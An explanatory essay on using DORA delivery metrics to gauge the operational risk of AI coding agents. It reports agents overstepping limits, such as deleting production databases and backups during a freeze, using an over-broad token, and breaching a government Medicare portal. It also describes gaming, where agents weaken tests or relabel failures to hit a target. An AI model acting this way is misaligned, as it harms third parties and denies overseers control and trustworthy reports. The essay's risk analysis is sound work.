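# Measuring the Operational Risk of Autonomous AI Agents with Software Delivery Metrics

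## Changes, deployments and the five delivery metrics

Software delivery metrics measure how quickly a software team gets its changes into use and how often those changes cause trouble once people rely on them. The best-known set comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google whose first study appeared in 2014. It is unrelated to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has the same abbreviation. DORA's set has five metrics, and most of the data for them is already in the systems a team uses to store, test and release its code.

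Teams adopted the delivery metrics to judge and improve how they work. The metrics might also help measure the risk of AI agents, which now write a large share of new code and sometimes merge and release it. A bad release is one of the more visible ways an agent can do harm, so a rise in failed releases could serve as a warning. How reliable that warning is depends on what the metrics count.

### From commit to rollback

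Suppose an online shop wants to charge less for shipping to nearby towns. A developer edits the few lines that compute the charge and records the edit as a commit in version control, the shared history of every file in the project. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits into the main copy of the code. Delivery metrics track changes. A change is a unit of edited code or configuration, usually one merged pull request.

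A colleague reviews the pull request, asks about anything odd, and approves it or sends it back. Meanwhile, a server runs the project's automated tests. This is part of continuous integration, which Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) describes as merging work into the main copy often, ideally several times a day, with quick tests on every change to expose serious regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). If a test fails, someone has to fix the change before it can go further. The developer merges the change once the tests pass and the reviewer approves.

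The new delivery charge reaches customers only with a deployment, which is a release of one or more changes to production, the system real users depend on. Some teams deploy after every merge. Others deploy on a schedule, releasing everything merged since the last deployment together. The number of changes in a deployment is its batch size. Large companies often release in steps. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) describes Amazon starting on one machine, moving to one small region and then to bigger ones, and taking most of a week to reach everywhere.

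Suppose the new code sets the delivery charge to zero whenever a customer leaves the postcode blank, and no test covers a blank postcode. Orders with free delivery start to pile up, an alert goes off, and the engineer on call declares an incident. The quickest remedy is a rollback, in which she puts the previous version back into production and leaves the repair for later. She could instead fix forward by writing a correction and releasing it at once as a "hotfix".

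Some changes leave only the second option. A rollback cannot restore a database column that the new version has deleted or recall an email or a payment. As paddo points out, a company also cannot roll back a mobile app that people have already installed.

### The five metrics in one invented month

Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, sorts the five into two groups. Throughput is about how many changes can move through the system over a period, and it has three metrics:

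- Change lead time: the time from the commit of a change to its deployment in production.
- Deployment frequency: the number of deployments in a given period, or the time between them.
- Failed deployment recovery time: the time taken to recover from a deployment that failed and needed immediate intervention.

Instability has two:

- Change failure rate: the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. DORA also writes "change fail rate".
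- Deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that were unplanned and happened because of an incident in production.

Deployment frequency is a count per unit of time, the two instability metrics are ratios with all deployments in the denominator, and the remaining two are durations. Harvey's definitions do not specify how to summarize many durations as one figure. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026), which simulates a team's delivery pipeline, uses the median for both, which keeps one very slow change or recovery from dominating the result.

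Here is a four-week month at the shop. Deployment 3 carried the faulty delivery charge.

| Deployment | Week | Hours from commit to production, for each change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20, 30 | No trouble |
| 2 | 1 | 26 | No trouble |
| 3 | 1 | 8, 44 | Failed; rollback after 20 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 28, 50 | No trouble at the time |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | No trouble |
| 6 | 2 | 31, 40, 52 | Failed; hotfix (deployment 7) after 3 hours |
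| 7 | 2 | 2 | Unplanned hotfix for deployment 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 22, 36 | No trouble |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | No trouble |
| 10 | 4 | 18, 33 | Failed; rollback after 1 hour |
| 11 | 4 | 29 | No trouble |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | Unplanned hotfix for a fault released in deployment 4 |

Twelve deployments in four weeks give a deployment frequency of 3 a week. Three of the twelve needed immediate intervention, so the change failure rate is 3/12, or 25%. Two were unplanned repairs, so the deployment rework rate is 2/12, or about 17%. The recoveries took 20 minutes, 1 hour and 3 hours, so the median recovery time is 1 hour (the mean is 87 minutes). The deployments carried 19 changes, with a median change lead time of 28 hours.

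The failed deployments and the rework deployments only partly overlap. Deployments 3 and 10 failed but led to no rework deployment, because a rollback was enough. Deployment 12 repaired an escaped defect, a fault that had passed review and testing and reached production. Deployment 4 had introduced the defect, which was latent for about two weeks, meaning it had not yet caused a visible failure. Because deployment 4 needed no intervention when it went out, it is not counted in the change failure rate. Alenezi values the rework rate mainly because it catches such cases, and sees it as the metric that would reveal hidden quality problems in AI-written code.

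The results also depend on counting rules that each team has to set. One way to recover, according to Puppet Labs, is to redeploy "the last good state". If the shop's tools log each rollback as a separate deployment, the same month has 14 deployments instead of 12. The change failure rate then falls to 21% and the rework rate rises to 29%, though customers' experience is the same.

Emergency repairs also raise deployment frequency, so Alenezi reports planned deployment frequency separately. Without its two hotfixes, the shop made 2.5 deployments a week.

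Automatic rollbacks are another unclear case. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe deployed its payment systems 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 deployments, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. If every rollback counts as a failure, the change failure rate is 18%. But some rollbacks may have been false alarms, and Stripe has not said how many. It is also debatable whether an automatic rollback is an "intervention".

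For reasons like these, Harvey advises teams to measure one application or service at a time and to follow it over months. He warns against combining figures from several teams or ranking the teams against each other. Systems as different as a bank's mainframe and a food-ordering app can both have a change failure rate of 10%.

### How the definitions moved

The original four metrics were deployment frequency, lead time for changes, mean time to recover and change fail rate. Puppet Labs and its partners analysed more than 9,200 survey responses for the 2014 report and looked for a single statistical factor, "IT performance", behind all four. They left change fail rate out of the factor because it did not correlate significantly with the other three. A year later, the researchers had grouped deployment frequency and lead time under throughput, and recovery time and change fail rate under stability.

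Recovery time changed most. Until 2023 it covered any interruption of service, so a power failure in a data centre counted the same as a faulty release. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA then renamed it failed deployment recovery time and limited it to failures caused by a change to production. It now fits better with the other delivery metrics, but the set no longer covers outages with other causes. DORA has asked about availability since 2018, and more broadly about reliability since 2021, but treats these as measures of how software runs, separate from how teams deliver it.

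In 2024 the researchers tested a suspicion that the change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of rework a team had to do. They asked about rework directly, and the deployment rework rate became the fifth metric. Recovery time moved to the throughput group, leaving the change failure rate and the deployment rework rate as the instability group. A team's "stability" figures from before and after 2024 may therefore not be comparable, because the older ones may include recovery time. Recovery time data has a similar break at 2023.

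DORA's own pages still differ on when change lead time ends. The history ends it at a "successful" production deployment, while the guide to the metrics requires only that the change be deployed. The two changes in the shop's deployment 3 would have longer lead times under the stricter wording, because the rollback took them out of production.

### What an AI agent does in the pipeline

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming task through the project's own tools. Older assistants completed the line or block that a developer was typing. With an agent, the developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It can finish by opening a pull request. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, dates the arrival of coding agents in everyday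 practice to the first half of 2025.

Other agents don't write the product's code. Some write tests, or repair a build (the automated assembly and testing of a new version) when it breaks. Others work on incidents, such as an agent that the hosting company Vercel introduced in June 2026. It can trace an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommend a fix for a person to approve. By default, it can read the system but not change it.

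Surveys commonly fold all of this into one variable, "AI adoption". Alenezi argues for splitting it in two:

- *AI-generated code* is a property of the change. A language model produced most of the content, whether through completion, a chat window or an agent, and the label still applies if a person edited the result.
- *Agentic action* is a property of the actor. An AI system plans and carries out several steps with access to tools and little direction at each step, and it may do so anywhere in the pipeline.

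AI-generated code and agentic action can occur separately. If the shop's developer had copied the delivery-charge code from a chatbot, then tested and released it herself, the change would be AI-generated but involve no agentic action. If she had written the code by hand and left an agent to deal with a failing test, there would be agentic action but no AI-generated code. A coding agent that writes a change and opens the pull request generates code and also takes agentic action. "Agent-authored change" is a narrower category than AI-generated code. It covers only changes whose content came mostly from an agent, whether or not a person reviewed or edited them.

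The distinction between AI-generated code and agentic action matters because they affect the metrics in different ways. AI-generated code affects the size of changes, the number of faults in them and the time reviewers need. Agentic action affects testing, the pace of releases and the speed of recovery, and it could easily improve a metric that AI-generated code makes worse. It also brings its own risk of masking, in which an agent makes a failing check pass without repairing the fault that the check detected, for example by weakening a test. The build then passes and the fault reaches production.

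### How much of the work agents start

The broadest count comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of these pull requests at 110 million for the month, about six times the March figure. GitHub sells coding agents and so has an interest in a large number, but its count is probably low. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the company counts only agents it can detect and calls the result a floor. The percentage of pull requests doesn't directly measure how much of the code agents wrote.

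Counts from outside the company are lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of July 2026 commits across 5,682 repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages, up from 0.48% in August 2025. Both counts rely on publicly visible marks, but some ways of merging remove them, and much work done in an editor appears under the developer's name alone. Part of the gap may still be real, since heavily used open-source projects could well be slower to allow agents.

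An opened pull request is only a proposal. Alenezi cites a dataset of 456,535 agent pull requests. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent, compared with 76.8% of human pull requests. More recent rates from Amplifying are much higher, at 91.1% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 84.7% for OpenAI's Codex.

Human review is less common than the pipeline above suggests. Amplifying also looked at 268 merged agent pull requests from the summer of 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). No person other than the author had reviewed 56% of these pull requests. The sample is small, and the share varied widely between agents.

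Vercel announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. But that count includes previews, which are temporary copies that let people look at a change before release, and paddo notes that agents produce a lot of them. DORA's five metrics concern releases to production, so they exclude previews.

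## Operational risk and the part of it that delivery metrics cover

Google's DORA team and a Google Cloud consulting group wrote *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) to help companies estimate the return on AI coding tools. They expect most companies to go through a "J-Curve", in which productivity and stability drop for a while before the gains arrive. They recommend that companies track their progress with two delivery metrics, change lead time and change failure rate, which they call "an operational early warning system".

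Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, similarly regards worsening stability metrics, "particularly rework rate", as an early sign of blind spots, technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later work harder) and "the risks of unchecked AI-assisted development".

Google's warning is mainly about money. Its readers want to know whether an investment is on course, and Google tells them to expect a temporary rise in instability as part of the "tuition cost" of adopting AI, though the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable. In Google's worked example, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Without a threshold, a company could treat that increase as either a warning sign or an expected part of adopting AI.

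### Five premises

Using the metrics to warn of harm from agents takes more than either organisation spells out. The proposal rests on five premises:

1. Coverage: the harms that matter show up in the metrics.
2. Validity: the metrics measure the quality of changes.
3. Detectability: a real deterioration would stand out from ordinary variation.
4. Attribution: a team could trace the deterioration to its agents.
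5. Timeliness: the signal would come early enough to act on.

A team could do without some of these for a time. If attribution fails, for instance, a jump in failed releases is still worth acting on, whoever wrote the code. Coverage matters most when the metrics show no problem, because a steady change failure rate is reassuring only about the harms it includes. A rising rate is a bad sign whatever it leaves out.

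Harvey describes the metrics as leading indicators of an organisation's performance and its employees' well-being, but as lagging indicators of how a team develops and delivers software. The metrics may therefore provide early warning of poor company results, but only after faulty releases have gone out.

### How banks define operational risk

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

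The committee sorts losses into seven types of event, and a software fault can cause several of them. An outage counts as "business disruption and system failures", a breach of privacy as "clients, products and business practices", and damage by hackers as "external fraud". A data-loading error or the negligent loss of a client's assets counts as "execution, delivery and process management". The other three types are internal fraud, damage to physical assets, and employment practices and workplace safety.

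The definition is too narrow for AI agents because it covers only the bank's own losses. Harm to an outsider counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through a fine or settlement. An agent can harm people who have no dealings with the company running it, and a measure of the risk from agents should include that harm.

Risk managers usually break such a risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The BIS, the international bank for central banks that hosts the Basel Committee, says that good risk management and resilience together reduce "the frequency and the impact" of operational risk events. In its simplest form:

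expected annual loss = loss events per year × average loss per event

The average loss can mislead, because most events may cost little while a few cost a great deal. Those few make up the tail of the loss distribution. A company may go for years without a tail loss and then have one larger than all its other losses combined.

### What each metric contributes

DORA's five metrics correspond to parts of this calculation, some more closely than others.

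| Metric | What it indicates about operational risk | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Exposure: how many releases could go wrong | Anything an agent does in production between releases |
| Change failure rate | Together with deployment frequency, the number of failed deployments | The size of each failure |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Severity, measured in hours | Losses that remain once the service is back |
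| Deployment rework rate | How often an incident leads to an unplanned deployment, even long after the fault went live | Incidents that people resolve in other ways, such as restoring a backup |
| Change lead time | At most, how quickly a correction could reach production | Both the frequency and the size of losses |

Google combines three of the metrics in a formula for the yearly cost of failed deployments. It multiplies the number of deployments by the change failure rate, the average recovery time and the cost of an hour's downtime. In its example, a company makes 50 deployments a year and 5% of them fail, which is 2.5 failures. Each failure takes 4 hours to recover from and downtime costs $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost is $1 million. With AI, the company makes 56 deployments and 6% fail, which raises the yearly cost by $344,000 to $1.344 million.

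This calculation multiplies frequency by severity, but it measures severity only by hours of downtime. A company can add other losses to lost sales in the hourly figure, such as reputational damage, which Google suggests including, but the total still grows in proportion to the hours of downtime. If a release destroys customers' records, that part of the loss doesn't double when the site stays down for twice as long. Google presents the calculation as a high-uncertainty estimate to start a discussion, and leaves out the rework rate for simplicity. The estimate may be good enough for a budget, which depends on the average year, but it is little help in assessing rare, very large losses.

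### Two teams with the same change failure rate

Suppose Team A and Team B each make 200 deployments in a year and each has ten failures, for a change failure rate of 5%. Every recovery takes an hour. Each hour of failure costs Team A $10,000, so it loses $100,000 over the year.

Nine of Team B's failures were like Team A's. The tenth was a deployment with a script that deleted customer records and their backups. The team rolled back within the hour and customers could order again, but the rollback did not restore the records. Re-entering the data the team could find and compensating customers cost another $3 million. Team B therefore lost $3.1 million, 31 times as much as Team A, although all five delivery metrics can be identical for the two teams.

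A slower recovery would not have made the difference much clearer. If Team B had needed 30 hours to recover from its worst failure, its median recovery time would still be one hour, and its mean would be 3.9 hours. Google's formula would give a cost of $390,000 for the year, but the true cost would be $3.39 million.

Team B may simply have been unlucky. Suppose one failed deployment in 100 destroys data at both teams. Each team's expected loss is then $400,000 a year, with $100,000 from the hours of trouble and $300,000 from a one-in-ten chance of a $3 million loss. Three quarters of the expected loss therefore comes from an event that doesn't happen in about 90% of years. Even over ten years and 100 failed deployments, a team has a 37% chance of never losing data.

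The Basel Committee requires larger banks to use ten years of loss data to calculate their capital, or at least five years if they are new to the method. No team has a record that long for coding agents, which became common only in 2025.

Agents could also change the mix of failures. Suppose Team A brings in agents and its change failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but failures that destroy data now happen once every five years instead of once every ten. The team's expected annual loss rises from $400,000 to $650,000, even though its changes fail half as often. These numbers are invented, and agents may turn out to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A team can't distinguish these cases by its change failure rate alone.

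### Databases deleted without a deployment

In Team B's case there was at least a failed deployment to count. Some of the best-known accidents with coding agents involved none.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from the coding platform Replit. By his account, reported in Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was meant to prevent any change to production. The agent ran commands directly on the live database, so no deployment failed. A team that keeps to a freeze makes no deployments, so its change failure rate for that period is undefined.

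The loss at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, followed a similar course. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Techzine, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it without asking. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad powers over PocketOS's systems at Railway, the company's cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to Railway deleted the production database and its backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

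Failed deployment recovery time would not include PocketOS's 30-hour outage, because the metric applies only to failed deployments and PocketOS lost its data through a direct command. The broader version that DORA used until 2023 would have included it. The deployment rework rate would rise only if PocketOS had to make an unplanned release to get running again, and loading data from an old copy does not count as a release.

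A third accident is harder to classify. Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club and AI Shipping Labs, was using Anthropic's Claude Code during a server migration when the agent ran commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases according to configuration files. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the commands deleted production infrastructure and backups. A team would record this as one failure if it logs every Terraform run as a deployment, but would not record it at all if it logs only new versions of its application. Even if recorded, the loss of 2.5 years of data would count the same in the change failure rate as the shop's 20-minute rollback.

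In some teams, a high change failure rate may also be a sign of danger outside deployments, because a team that tests its releases poorly may be careless with access tokens too. But the agent at PocketOS could do so much damage because the token's permissions were too broad and the same call could delete the backups. Neither weakness makes an ordinary release more likely to fail, so a team with excellent tests and a low change failure rate could have both.

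### Agents that repair production

Delivery metrics better capture some of the harm that agents cause during an incident. Boris Tane, a software entrepreneur, has proposed putting agents first on call to investigate alerts, fix what they can and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but also expects that agents will one day face a complex incident they can't handle and make it worse by trying. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents were still working.

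The effect on the metrics depends on how the incident began and what the agents did. If a faulty deployment started it, the extra hours would lengthen the failed deployment recovery time. If the agents released repeated hotfixes, each would count towards the deployment rework rate, and those that failed would raise the change failure rate. But if a hardware fault started the incident and the agents responded by restarting servers or altering data directly, none of the five metrics would change. Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, but the deletions at Replit and PocketOS show that agents with access to production sometimes take drastic steps on their own.

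### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an organisation that had no part in running it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia.

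The agent found that, without an account or password, it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access, which it says happened during "internal training and evaluation".

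OpenAI's delivery metrics would not be expected to change, because the agent was doing research and was not releasing any OpenAI product. At Services Australia, no deployment had failed. The agent had exploited a weakness in a portal that was already in use, and OpenAI described no damage that would have taken the portal out of service.

Only the repair could have affected a delivery metric. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day and had begun repairs by 14 September. If it released an unplanned fix, its deployment rework rate would have risen nearly three months after the breach. The increase would indicate an incident at Services Australia, but OpenAI's own metrics would still not reflect it.

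### A leak while the service stays up

The remaining case does begin with a deployment. Suppose an agent writes a page where the online shop's customers can look up past orders. The code doesn't check who is asking, so any customer can see a stranger's name and address by changing the order number in the URL. The tests pass, the page loads quickly and no alert goes off. The shop records one more deployment and no failure, which slightly improves its change failure rate.

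Six weeks later a customer reports the problem, and the team releases a hotfix within an hour. As with the defect in the shop's deployment 4, only the rework rate rises, unless someone marks the original deployment as failed. In that case the team also has to decide whether recovery took an hour or six weeks, because DORA's definition of recovery time doesn't specify when to start measuring.

Neither figure would measure the harm, which depends on how many addresses strangers saw and what they did with them. A hotfix closes the page, but strangers keep any addresses they have already copied. The shop might also be fined, which the Basel definition would include as legal risk, even though every customer could place orders throughout.

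### Service-level objectives and incident registers

People usually respond to such cases by saying that no sensible team relies on delivery metrics alone. DORA itself treats availability and reliability separately from the delivery metrics. Two other instruments could cover much of what the five metrics omit.

One is the service-level objective, a target for how well a service should work from the user's side. A team might aim for 99.9% availability over 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would have cut availability over such a period to about 96%, well below the target, whether the cause was a deployment, a direct command or a power failure. The harm in the Medicare breach and the shop's leak was not downtime, so an availability target would not have covered it. A team could also set targets for lost or exposed data, but would first need a way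 to detect the loss or exposure.

The other is an incident register, a list of harmful events with the cause and cost of each. Under the Basel Committee's rules, banks must have documented procedures for identifying and recording losses, auditors must review those procedures regularly, and supervisors can ask a bank to sort its losses by type of event. The OECD's monitor, which has entries for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, is a public register of incidents involving AI, though its short summaries are labelled "AI generated". A company's own register could include a deleted database, a leak of addresses and a breach at someone else's organisation, and record their very different costs.

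But a register contains only what somebody has noticed. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach in its own records. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma concludes that companies running agents should not expect to see such behaviour without "dedicated runtime monitoring", which means watching what the agents do as they do it. Unlike DORA's metrics, this monitoring records an agent's actions whether or not they lead to a release.

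Thoughtworks accepted part of this argument years before its remark about AI. In 2021 and 2022, it warned against tools that compute the stability metrics purely from release pipelines, because pipeline data can't show which failures had a real effect on users. It wanted teams to add data on incidents that degrade the service. That improves the count of failures but keeps the emphasis on degraded service, so it could miss a leak like the one on the shop's order page, which kept working normally.

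Under this reply, therefore, the coverage premise does not hold for the five metrics alone. If a team needs objectives, a register and monitoring of its agents to learn about the worst harms, its warning comes from these additions. The additions also lack some of the advantages of the delivery metrics. A busy team records new deployments every day, whereas a register of serious incidents may gain one or two entries a year, each written after the damage is done.

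The premise that delivery metrics cover operational risk does hold for a narrower class of harm, namely faults that reach production in a deployment and soon disrupt the service enough for someone to step in. Coding agents now draft a large share of all changes, and any of those changes could contain such a fault. A warning limited to these faults would still be useful if the other four premises held.

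## Whether the change failure rate measures the quality of changes

Forsgren, Kim and Humble, who did much of the early research behind the delivery metrics, call the change failure rate "a key quality metric" in *Measure Software Delivery Performance with Four Key Metrics* (2021). They compare it to a lean manufacturing measure called "percent complete and accurate", the share of work that reaches the next step without needing correction. If the comparison holds, a rising change failure rate means a team's changes are getting worse.

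A measure has construct validity if it reflects the trait that people use it to judge. A team's change failure rate depends partly on the quality of its changes, but also on how closely the team watches production, what it counts as a failure and how readily it rolls back changes. A team that rolls back at the slightest doubt can therefore have a higher rate than one that leaves faulty code running.

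### How DORA infers a trait from survey answers

DORA infers "delivery performance" from survey answers because nobody can observe it directly. In the preface to *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2022) say they emailed invitations to their mailing lists each year and asked readers to invite colleagues, a method known as snowball sampling. In 2014 they replaced most of the earlier yes/no questions with scales, typically running from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

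DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) uses happiness to explain the next step. Happy people tend to feel, think and act in certain ways, so their answers to questions about all three should rise and fall together. If they do, the researchers assume that one underlying trait, called a latent construct, explains the pattern. They test this with confirmatory factor analysis, and revise or drop a construct whose indicators don't "gel". They also check whether the construct relates to others as expected, because a happiness score that rose with sadness would cast doubt on the measure or the theory.

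In its simplest form, the statistical model is:

score on a measure = loading × trait + everything else

The loading shows how strongly the measure follows the trait. If the scores are standardised and the "everything else" terms are unrelated, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. For example, if three measures each have a loading of 0.8, any two of them have a correlation of 0.64. A fourth measure with a loading of 0.1 has a correlation of only 0.08 with each of the others, and the trait explains 1% of its variation, so a researcher would normally leave it out.

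### An outlier since 2014

DORA's researchers left the change failure rate out in 2014, and it still fit poorly after they brought it back a year later. RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024) quotes DORA's 2024 report as saying that the analysis had "long had an outlier". RedMonk is an analyst firm, and Google is one of its clients.

The change failure rate also did not always follow DORA's performance tiers. Until 2025, DORA used cluster analysis to group survey responses with similar delivery metrics, then labelled the groups from "low" to "elite". The medium group had a higher change failure rate than the low group in 2016, and a lower one than the high group in 2024. DX's *2024 DORA report* (2024) explains that DORA had to choose whether to rank teams that deployed more often and failed more often above slower teams with fewer failures. DORA ranked the faster teams higher, but a risk manager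 might well have done the opposite.

DORA responded in 2024 with its question about rework. It asked roughly how many deployments in the past six months were unplanned fixes for bugs that users could see. The answers correlated strongly with the change failure rate, so the two metrics now form the instability group.

The strong correlation is some evidence that the two metrics reflect a common trait, but they could also be correlated for other reasons. The same person answers both questions, so a general impression that releases go badly could raise both answers. One bad release can also add to both figures, as when the online shop's deployment 6 failed and deployment 7 repaired it. Two measures also provide only one correlation, which is too little to test whether a single trait explains both.

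The change failure rate can still be a good count of failed deployments, because DORA's analysis tested only whether it belongs with the speed metrics in a measure of delivery performance. It can also be worth tracking even if it is unrelated to speed. If it rose and fell with deployment frequency, it would add little to a warning system that already tracked deployments.

Noise is a less reassuring explanation for the misfit. Random errors in the answers weaken a correlation:

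observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. Suppose the true correlation between speed and the change failure rate is 0.6. If the speed measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the failure measure only 0.2, the observed correlation is 0.24. The change failure rate would then look like a separate trait even though it was mostly guesswork. Its link with rework is evidence that it isn't pure noise, but a respondent's general impression could also produce that link.

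DORA has tested the metrics mainly against organisational performance. Forsgren and her co-authors linked delivery performance to profitability, productivity and market share. A test of the change failure rate as a measure of quality would check whether services with a higher rate also have more escaped defects. DORA's 2016 survey added questions about defects and security repairs, but the same respondents also reported the change failure rate. A stronger test would compare recorded failures with defects that someone else had found.

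### Survey answers and system records

Surveys are quick and can reach thousands of organisations. The 2023 survey had nearly 3,000 respondents, some from paid panels that DORA used to reach groups and industries its own contacts would miss. But an approximate answer can hide a large change. If a questionnaire offers "0–15%" and "16–30%" as answers for the change failure rate, a team whose rate triples from 4% to 12% gives the same answer both times, while a team that goes from 15% to 16% gives a different one. The method may be good enough to compare thousands of teams, but a single team could not rely on it to detect a rise in its own failure rate.

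Telemetry, the data that version control, deployment and incident systems record automatically, avoids the rounding and the reliance on memory. In *Measuring Software Delivery Performance Using the Four Key Metrics of DevOps*, Sallin, Kropp and colleagues (2021) tried it with a ten-person team building parcel-sorting software at Swiss Post. Their program detected each deployment from the logs, looked up the commits it contained and calculated how long each had taken to reach production. This worked well for the two speed metrics.

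Sallin and colleagues could not rely on the incident system to measure Swiss Post's change failure rate, because a capable team often rolls back a bad release before anyone opens an incident. Instead, they had the team report each failed deployment on a web form. The rate was therefore the number of deployments that people judged to have failed, divided by an automatic count of all deployments.

In *Fully Automated DORA Metrics Measurement for Continuous Improvement*, Rüegger and colleagues (2024) later removed the manual step and calculated all the metrics in real time over four weeks for 37 microservices, the small separate programs that make up a larger system. Their figures are for individual services, whereas surveys usually ask about a whole team. Automation makes the counting consistent, but somebody still has to decide which recorded events to treat as failures.

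### Five ways to count a failure

Sallin and colleagues also searched blogs and company articles for ways to measure the change failure rate. They found nine articles that defined it, using five different methods. These methods give different results for the online shop's invented month of 12 deployments.

| How the team identifies failures | Deployments it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A "fix release" comes next | 6 and 11 | 17% |
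| A commit message mentions a hotfix | 7 and 12 | 2 hotfixes, but no rate |
| Monitoring detects a failure | 3, if the alarms missed the others | 8% |
| The team marks the deployment as failed | 3, 6 and 10 | 25% |
| The team rolls back | 3 and 10 | 17% |

Two methods give a change failure rate of 17%, but they count none of the same deployments as failures. The fix-release method also counts deployment 11, which caused no trouble, only because it came before deployment 12, the hotfix for a fault from deployment 4.

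The original definition gives yet another rate, 33%. Forsgren, Kim and Humble included any change that "subsequently requires remediation", whether or not the repair was immediate, so deployment 4 also counts.

An imperfect rule for counting failures can still reveal a deterioration if the team applies it consistently. But even a fixed rule can mislead if agents change how the team responds to failures. If an agent can write a hotfix in ten minutes, engineers may stop rolling back bad releases. A team that counts only rollbacks would then see its change failure rate fall, even with as many bad releases as before.

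A failed automated build usually stops a fault before release, whereas a failed deployment has already put one into production. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026), which includes a pilot study of public build records, does not treat a failed build as a failed change. Researchers can be tempted to do so because build records are plentiful and easy to get, and the two kinds of failure look a little alike.

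### Combining unlike services

Simple arithmetic supports Harvey's warning against combining figures from different services. Suppose a team runs a payment service and a promotional site.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 4 failures in 20 deployments (20%) | 5 in 20 (25%) |
| Promotional pages | 2 in 80 (2.5%) | 6 in 200 (3%) |
| Both together | 6 in 100 (6%) | 11 in 220 (5%) |

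Both services got worse, but the combined rate improved because the safer service made up a larger share of the deployments. Agents could easily cause this shift if the team trusted them with promotional pages first. Separate figures for each service, like those of Rüegger and colleagues, would show the deterioration.

Some software doesn't fit the definition. An open-source library, for example, has no production system of its own, because other people build it into theirs. *Benchmarking Open Source DevOps* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) describes a study that concluded that DORA's benchmark cannot apply to open-source projects and proposed substitutes such as a "Bug Issues Rate".

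In *A Framework for Automating the Measurement of DevOps Research and Assessment*, Wilkes, Milani and Storey (2023) adapted DORA's metrics and calculated them for 304 popular open-source repositories. They found the metrics most informative for following one project over time, especially where a jump in a metric coincided with a major event. They also recommend including how critical each bug is, where that information exists. Without it, a spelling mistake can count as much as a loss of data.

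### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Harvey's example is an order that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year. Sallin and colleagues advise companies not to reward teams for better metrics. A team that has to halve its change failure rate can improve its testing, but it can also lower the rate by recording urgent repairs as planned work.

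An agent can create the same problem, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a team makes 200 deployments and reverses 12 of them, for a change failure rate of 6%. The team asks an agent to classify the reversals and mentions that the target is 4%. If the agent labels five of them "planned adjustments", the rate falls to 3.5%. The rate may also change when the team switches to a new model that classifies reversals differently, even if the releases are no better or worse.

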